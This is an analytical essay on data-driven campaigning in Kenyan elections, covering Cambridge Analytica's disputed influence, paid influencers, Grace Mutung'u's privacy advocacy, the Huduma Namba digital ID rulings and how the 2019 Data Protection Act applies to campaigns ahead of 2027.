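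The regulator had warned that it might shut down the internet if violence broke out. On 2 August, six days before the vote, it promised on Twitter that it would not, though it would close "fake websites" (Techweez, 2017). The promise is consistent with all of these explanations. Minutes of the government's discussions would be the best evidence for choosing between them, but none are public. The next best evidence is how governments behave when their interests favour one choice and the costs favour another.

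Uganda doesn't fit the hypothesis well. By Mutung'u's own account, its president was quite active on social media in 2016, but his government blocked it anyway. Kenya's government was also willing to censor. In January 2018, it ordered four television stations off the air while Odinga staged a mock swearing-in, but it left social media running. It may still have found the platforms useful, or it may have left them alone only because blocking them would have hurt the economy far more than taking a few stations off the air.

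The protests of June 2024 looked like a better test, because young Kenyans were using X and TikTok to organise against the government. If the government had kept the internet on only because it gained from what people posted, it now had a reason to switch it off. The regulator again promised not to do so, and the Internet Society's *The Internet Stays on in Kenya* welcomed the decision. The next day, as police fired on protesters, the monitoring group NetBlocks recorded a major drop in connectivity. The operators blamed faults in undersea cables. The episode favours the cost explanation if they were right, and Mutung'u's if the cut was deliberate.

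### Did any of this change votes?

No public evidence shows that Cambridge Analytica changed the result of either election. Three academics who study African elections argued in The Conversation in 2018 that its influence had been massively exaggerated. Before the 2017 vote, they had set up Facebook profiles with different backgrounds and found the same negative message on all of them. They added that most Kenyans were not on Facebook, and that the firm's candidate in Nigeria had lost in 2015.

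The Facebook test is useful, but it could not detect some kinds of targeting. An invented profile would not appear on any list of phone numbers or email addresses that a campaign had uploaded, so it would not have been shown adverts aimed at the people on those lists. The test also could not detect targeting by text message or in WhatsApp groups. A 2021 article in The Elephant, a Kenyan publication, found too little public evidence to assess how far campaigns had used micro-targeting in 2013 or 2017. The available evidence pointed to basic targeting by ethnicity.

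The numbers also make a decisive effect in 2017 unlikely. Kenyatta finished about 650,000 votes above the 50% he needed for an outright win. To produce that surplus by winning over other candidates' supporters on Facebook, the firm would have had to convert about one in eight of the 5 million Kenyans Nyabola counted on the platform. In 2013 he passed 50% by only about 4,100 votes, so even a small influence could have made the difference. If SCL's work did, it was probably through ordinary polling and branding, including T-shirts.

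Experiments published in 2025 disagree about how much personal data adds to persuasion. Francesco Salvi and colleagues, in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 Americans debate either a person or a chatbot. The chatbot was more persuasive than human opponents when it knew basic facts about the participant, such as age and political affiliation. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that personalisation mattered much less than how the developers had trained and prompted the chatbot. Both teams measured opinions after a live conversation, not how Kenyans vote after seeing an advert. The academics in The Conversation thought ethnicity, patronage and a candidate's credibility mattered more to Kenyan voters than messaging.

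### The permanent campaign

Mutung'u also saw a less direct effect, telling Women in Identity in 2019 that firms like Cambridge Analytica had taught Kenyan politicians to be "perpetually politically active with messages and memes". In Global Voices' *How to use social media to win an election* (2023), Allan Cheboi, an investigator at the civic technology group Code for Africa, said influencers had learned from the firm too. They heard that it claimed to be paid in millions, he said, and asked why they couldn't have the money themselves.

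The scandal can't have created this market, because Wright listed Kenyan influencers among the consultants that campaigns had already used in 2017. The market was busy by 2022. The Elephant described a "527 militia", named after the 527 shillings (about $5) that each member earned for pushing a campaign's messages. In BBC News' *Kenya election*, Abraham Mutai, a strategist on Odinga's campaign trail, said it was more effective to pay leading influencers to discuss a subject over a week, because the conversation then looks unpaid. Allen wrote in *Africa, beware the dangers that digital influence poses for elections* that the trade was largely Kenyan.

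All of that was election work, but Mutung'u claimed that campaigning had become permanent, and the stronger evidence for this comes from the years between elections. According to TechCabal's *Why Kenya plans to spend $775K on 30 influencers ahead of 2027*, the government paid influencers to drown out its critics during the 2024 protests, though the critics outnumbered them. In January 2026 the same outlet reported that the information ministry planned to spend 100 million shillings a year on amplifying government messages. It would pay 10 large influencers 100,000 shillings a quarter and 20 smaller ones 50,000, and require them to create and promote hashtags.

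Those retainers come to only 8 million shillings a year. The ministry intended the rest for tools to counter what it calls misinformation and for influencers' attendance at government forums, so the 30 would earn far less than the headline figure. The plan was still a draft, but it fits Mutung'u's description well, with the state as the campaigner. It also needs no voter register or list of phone numbers, because people have already chosen to follow the influencers.

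## Can data protection law safeguard Kenyan elections?

Kenya's 2010 constitution protects privacy, but in 2017 the country had no general law on personal data. Article 31 protects people from having details of their private or family life unnecessarily demanded or disclosed. It does not specify who may hold a list of voters, how they may use it or who would prevent misuse. In her Harvard talk that October, according to the Berkman Klein Center, Mutung'u called for laws that would "protect people from both companies and their own government". She developed the argument in KICTANet's *Data Protection in Kenya* (2018), a policy brief she wrote with another lawyer, Mercy Mutemi.

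### From a right to a working law

Courts could enforce Article 31 to some extent even without an Act to implement it. In April 2018 the High Court considered a government plan to find counterfeit handsets with equipment that could read phone users' call records. The court held that the plan would limit privacy, so the state had to show that the limit was rational, necessary and proportionate. But somebody has to bring such a case, and Kenyan courts had held that petitioners must show how the alleged breach affected them. A voter who gets an unwanted text rarely knows who passed on her number, so she would struggle to name the right defendant.

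Narrower laws protected bank customers, patients and witnesses, among others. One of them, the Private Security Regulation Act, already barred people from reusing details collected from visitors at building entrances, so a guard who sold pages from a visitors' book in 2017 was breaking the law. The rumoured trade in those books despite the ban suggests that a new statute alone would not be enough. Mutung'u and Mutemi also wanted an independent authority with powers to investigate and punish. Two earlier data protection bills, from 2009 and 2012, had never reached Parliament, and the first would not have covered private companies.

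The most important rule for elections is purpose limitation. An organisation that collects data must state what the data is for, and it needs fresh consent before using it for something else. People cannot vote without giving the IEBC their details, so they cannot realistically protect themselves by withholding data. The IEBC could use a phone number to tell a voter that her polling station had moved, but an official who sold the number to a candidate would be breaking the law, and so would an agent who resold it. To cover both of them, the law has to bind the state as well as companies.

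Another reason Mutung'u and Mutemi included the state was that since 2015 the government had been merging records of births, taxes, elections and much else into one population register. They argued that nobody should use this data for political profiling. They wanted the authority to be independent of the government because "political parties form the government".

They also wrote that government data had helped to mobilise new voters in certain areas in 2017, and that it was "highly probable" that the same data had been used for micro-targeting. This is the weakest part of the brief, because it rests on a Privacy International article about Cambridge Analytica and no record of the data being transferred for that purpose has come to light. The case for a safeguard doesn't depend on this claim, since a ruling party that controls identity records has the means and the motive to misuse them.

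### An open register or a private one?

The voter register is a hard case for this argument because secrecy would also harm elections. At Harvard, Mutung'u called this "a delicate balance". She said that Kenyans need to see the register to satisfy themselves that it is clean, but that the IEBC had shared too much personal information.

Members of KICTANet's mailing list had argued over the same problem that July, in the thread where Rad! pointed out that software could read photographs of a printed register. Patrick Mulwa proposed that the IEBC publish only parts of each voter's name, ID number and location, much as a bank shows only a few digits of a card number. John Walubengo replied that this would defeat the purpose, because parties want to check the register for duplicate, fake or underage entries. He preferred to let people see the full data and penalise those who abused it.

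Some arithmetic supports Walubengo's objection. If the register showed only the last four digits of each ID number, there would be 10,000 possible endings, and each would belong to about 2,000 of the roughly 20 million voters. If someone had entered the same ID number under two names, an auditor could not pick out that pair. Even in a polling station of 700 voters, about 24 pairs would match by chance.

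With full names, an auditor could look for entries that share a name and the same four digits. But full names would help a trader just as much, because someone with a visitors' book could match its names and ID numbers to the register in the same way and would rarely confuse two people. The copies that the IEBC supplied on request, with names and truncated ID numbers, therefore gave less protection than they appeared to. Mulwa's version, which would have shortened the names too, would have hindered traders much more but would have made the register nearly useless for an audit.

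Conditional access lets auditors check the register fully, but it doesn't technically prevent recipients from sharing the file, and a trader needs only one who is willing. The obvious recipients are the political parties, which are both the most eager auditors of the register and the most likely customers for a list of voters. A party could check the file for dead voters and then give it to an SMS agent. Penalties would deter this only if the IEBC could prove whose copy had leaked, for example by making small, harmless differences between the copies.

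The two proposals can be combined by giving the public a limited register and giving the full one to auditors who accept conditions. Neither register has to include phone numbers, because they aren't needed to find duplicate voters.

Mutung'u herself wrote in the thread about how people used the data. Another member, John Kieti, feared that candidates would get phone numbers from the IEBC's databases in the last week of the campaign. She replied that this was a reason for a data protection law, because "it should not be legal" to access the register for bulk SMS or other business purposes. She added that, thankfully, there were already guidelines against unsolicited political texts. Three days later a member of the list pasted in a message he had just received from a candidate for the county assembly, addressed to "Nairobi Central Ward Voter". The guidelines had not stopped this message,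 though one text is not enough to establish where the sender got the number.

### Huduma Namba and the courts

In November 2018 the National Assembly amended the law on identity cards to create a single register of everyone living in Kenya, including children. The government marketed the scheme as Huduma Namba, Swahili for "service number". Each person would get a unique number, and the register would draw on other state databases. Mutung'u saw a connection with elections. In Ubisecure's podcast *Let's Talk About Digital Identity with Grace Mutung'u*, recorded after the first court ruling, she said she had come to digital identity through the 2017 campaign, when politicians used voter register data to target voters.

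Three human rights bodies challenged the scheme in court. Mutung'u helped the petitioners with research and gave expert evidence for one of them, the Kenya Human Rights Commission. The High Court of Kenya's *Nubian Rights Forum & 2 others v Attorney General & 6 others* (2020) summarises her testimony, which dealt mainly with children. She argued that a child's record should contain facts, such as the schools attended, but not opinions, such as the reasons for a poor exam result. She also argued that children should be able to have their data destroyed when they grow up, and she wanted an assurance that nobody would export it to train artificial intelligence systems.

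She objected more broadly to centralisation, telling the judges that whoever can view all the data has a lot of power and that the scheme could take Kenya back towards centralised rule. Under cross-examination she conceded that she was not familiar with the system's architecture, which weakened her evidence on its technical risks. She was not responsible for the secrecy around the system, however. The Kenya Human Rights Commission had asked the interior ministry for technical details in December 2018 and received no reply.

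She told Ubisecure that the scheme would also exclude people, because it enrolled those who already had identity documents. Communities near the borders often lack these documents, as do many Nubians, whose ancestors served in the world wars and were then settled in Kenya by the British. Manual workers' worn fingerprints are also hard for a scanner to read, as elections had already shown. Kenyans who cannot get an identity card or passport cannot register to vote, so a scheme that relied on existing documents would extend this long-standing disadvantage from elections to other public services.

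The High Court ruled on 30 January 2020, after Parliament had passed the Data Protection Act. The judges struck down the collection of DNA and satellite location data. They said the rest of the scheme could proceed only after the government enacted a comprehensive regulatory framework. They agreed that the law did too little to protect children's data, and that the new Act would have little effect without a commissioner and regulations.

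They did not accept the objection to centralisation, reasoning that every biometric system needs strong security rules, whether centralised or not. They also found insufficient evidence of discrimination against Nubians, and held that the risk of exclusion called for regulation but did not make the scheme unconstitutional. Mutung'u's side therefore won safeguards for the database but did not change its design.

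The second ruling, on 14 October 2021, tested whether the Act bound the state in practice. The government had begun issuing cards without a data protection impact assessment, which identifies how an organisation's use of data could harm people and how to reduce the risk. The High Court declared the roll-out illegal and stopped it until the government had completed an assessment. In *Why Kenya's digital ID roll-out must face up to data protection risks*, Mutung'u welcomed participation and risk assessment as checks on the state, and warned of governments "using data for political campaigning, in ways that threaten democracy".

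A campaign can use a central register to contact people only if their contact details are current. Mutung'u reports in *Kenya's transition to digital ID not without risks* that, once the cards were printed, the government texted more than 2.2 million people about them and only about 300,000 responded. Officials suspected that many young people had changed their SIM cards after taking out mobile loans. A party that obtained the same phone numbers would have had the same difficulty reaching people.

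The government later replaced Huduma Namba with Maisha Namba. Haki na Sheria and the Katiba Institute sued over it in 2023, and Privacy International filed expert testimony in June 2024. The court was still hearing witnesses in early 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Advocates pick privacy, inclusion holds in Kenya's Maisha Namba digital ID system*. Litigation had delayed a central identity database and added conditions to it, but the government had not given up the idea.

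### What the Act requires of a campaign

The Data Protection Act of 2019 applies to parties, candidates, the IEBC, observers and volunteers. The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC), which enforces it, explains their duties in its *Guidance Notes for Electoral Purposes* (2024). Anyone who uses personal data needs a lawful basis, such as consent, a legal obligation, a public task or a legitimate interest that does not unduly harm the person whose data it is.

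The IEBC can rely on its public task to maintain the register. A voter cannot make it delete her name or ID number, but she can object to its use of her phone number or email address. This fits auditors' needs fairly well. The IEBC would protect more people if it removed contact details from any copy it shares, rather than waiting for voters to object.

Parties must get consent before they add someone to a membership list, and they bear the burden of proving it. They must tell people what the data is for and who will receive it. Voters can ask a campaign where it got their details, and the campaign must erase those details if they object to political marketing. Regulations made under the Act also require anyone who handles personal data to canvass for political support to register with the ODPC, however small the operation.

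Micro-targeting remains legal. The ODPC's guidance does not ban it, but gives voters who receive automated political adverts the right to know why they are seeing them. A party may send different messages to young and old members if they agreed to that use of their data. The woman in the earlier example, whose number a guard sold from a visitors' book in Kisumu, would have a good complaint against everyone who handled it, but she would still have to find out who they were.

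Sorting voters by surname is harder to classify. The Act treats data that reveals a person's "ethnic social origin" as sensitive and sets stricter conditions for using it. A surname alone can hardly count, because otherwise every list of names in Kenya would be sensitive. But a campaign that writes "probably Luo" beside a name has created a record of ethnicity, even if the guess is wrong. The Act lets a non-profit body with a political aim process sensitive data about its members and regular contacts, if it has safeguards and doesn't disclose the data outside the body without consent. That exception would not cover strangers on a purchased list. The ethnic targeting of 2017 would therefore usually be illegal now, if a court accepted that an inference from a name counts as sensitive data.

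The Act's definition of sensitive data covers "conscience" and "belief" but doesn't name political opinions, which Mutung'u and Mutemi had included in their definition, as European law does. A campaign could therefore argue that a note of how someone votes is ordinary personal data.

### The party lists and the 2027 election

The first large test came in June 2021, when Kenyans discovered that parties had listed them as members without their consent. By 24 June the ODPC had received more than 200 complaints, according to Nation's *Agency pledges action after complaints over political parties 'data breach'*. The ODPC and the Registrar of Political Parties met and agreed that the parties should remove the complainants' names.

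Two hundred complaints is about one for every 80,000 of the roughly 16 million people on the parties' membership registers. The count is a poor measure of how common the practice was, because it could include only people who had checked their status and knew where to complain. Asking a random sample of listed members whether they had joined would give a much better estimate.

The remedy was also narrow, since removing a name helps only the person who complained and does not reveal where the party got the data. Nation reported no penalty. The cases should have been fairly easy, because a party without evidence of consent would have had no defence. In fairness to the ODPC, its commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, had been in the job for only seven months, and the government had published the general regulations only in draft.

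In November 2021 the Registrar put party membership services online, so that people could check whether a party had listed them and resign if it had. Until then they had to write to the party and send the Registrar a copy. The online service was more practical, but people still had to discover and correct what a party had done. Vellum's *Elections 2022*, an opinion article, criticised the ODPC for not training parties in the new law and warned that the office might not act against politicians who broke it. Another opinion article, Vellum's *Election Data Concerns*, alleged that parties were illegally acquiring the voter register to identify voters in each constituency, though a party can obtain some register data lawfully.

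The main problem now seems to be awareness of the rules rather than the rules themselves. The ODPC published guidance on elections before the 2022 vote, and its *E Bulletin 22nd Edition* (2026) lists this guidance with more than a dozen other notes, on subjects from health data to digital lenders. Yet a year before the 2027 election, Mwanaspoti's *What new electoral privacy rules mean for you* still presented the electoral rules as new. Few voters will ask a candidate where he got their number if they don't know that they can.

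Fines may not deter the largest campaigns. Section 63 of the Act caps an administrative fine at 5 million shillings (just under $40,000), or 1 percent of a business's annual turnover if that is lower. The 5 million shilling maximum is a minor expense for a presidential campaign, although it is more than 60 times the price of a list of local voters, which a ward candidate could reportedly buy for about 79,000 shillings in 2017.

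The IEBC's new election technology offers a clearer test for 2027. The ODPC's guidance requires an impact assessment from any body that collects biometric data, and the commission will scan voters' fingerprints. The Huduma Namba ruling of 2021 shows that a court may halt a state project that lacks one. The Act also allows an organisation to collect only data that is adequate, relevant and not excessive for its purpose. Maraga's coalition objects to the recording of voters' education, which could be useful to someone planning a campaign but which the IEBC would find hard to justify under this rule.

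### Restraining the government

A data commissioner may be unable or unwilling to restrain the government. Kassait had been the IEBC's director of voter registration and election operations before she became responsible for regulating it. Her experience could help her understand the system, but she would also be judging former colleagues and possibly procedures she had run herself. In its 2020 judgment, the High Court of Kenya identified a more general weakness in the commissioner's powers to exempt some uses of data from the Act and to issue codes for sharing data between government departments, and it wanted regulations to govern both. Departmental sharing would be a convenient way for a ruling party to obtain identity records.

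The courts have so far been a stronger check on the state than the ODPC. They stopped Huduma Namba in 2021 because petitioners could see what the government was doing. It had announced the scheme, enrolled millions of people and started issuing cards, so the missing assessment was easy to prove. But if an official secretly copied part of the population register for a party, nobody outside would know there was anything to sue over. The objection therefore applies most strongly to the misuse that Mutung'u feared most, the state quietly passing data to the party in power.

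Technical measures could help. One expert witness in the Huduma Namba case described Estonia's system, which logs every official look-up and lets citizens see who has viewed their records. If the IEBC's database had a similar log that someone outside the commission could inspect, it would be easier to trace leaks by "rogue officials", which CIPIT suspected in 2018.

### What a lawful message can still do

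Even if every campaign complied fully with the Act, much of Kenya's ethnic campaigning would be unaffected. The Act controls how campaigns get and use personal data, not whether their messages are divisive. A party could still send its reworked Bible verses to members who had agreed to receive them. Messages could also spread through radio, rallies, paid influencers and family WhatsApp groups without a list of voters. The law would mainly affect unsolicited texts sent to people because of their surnames.

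Individual consent also works poorly for groups. Mutung'u told Ubisecure that "your privacy is also other people's privacy", because data about one person helps others draw conclusions about similar people. If enough members of a community tell a party what they fear, the party can guess what the rest fear. Those who refused to take part never gave consent that they could withdraw, and a message sent to the whole community may not use their data.

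Her case for the law still stands despite these limits. A campaign that cannot cheaply buy names, phone numbers and polling stations has to work harder to reach people one by one, and voters gain some power to find out who is using their data. But in the Harvard talk she said people spread false stories because Kenyan elections are "a life and death situation" for those who want to win. She did not claim that data was the root of the problem, and she suggested asking the people behind harmful content what they really wanted to talk about and looking for a way to settle it.
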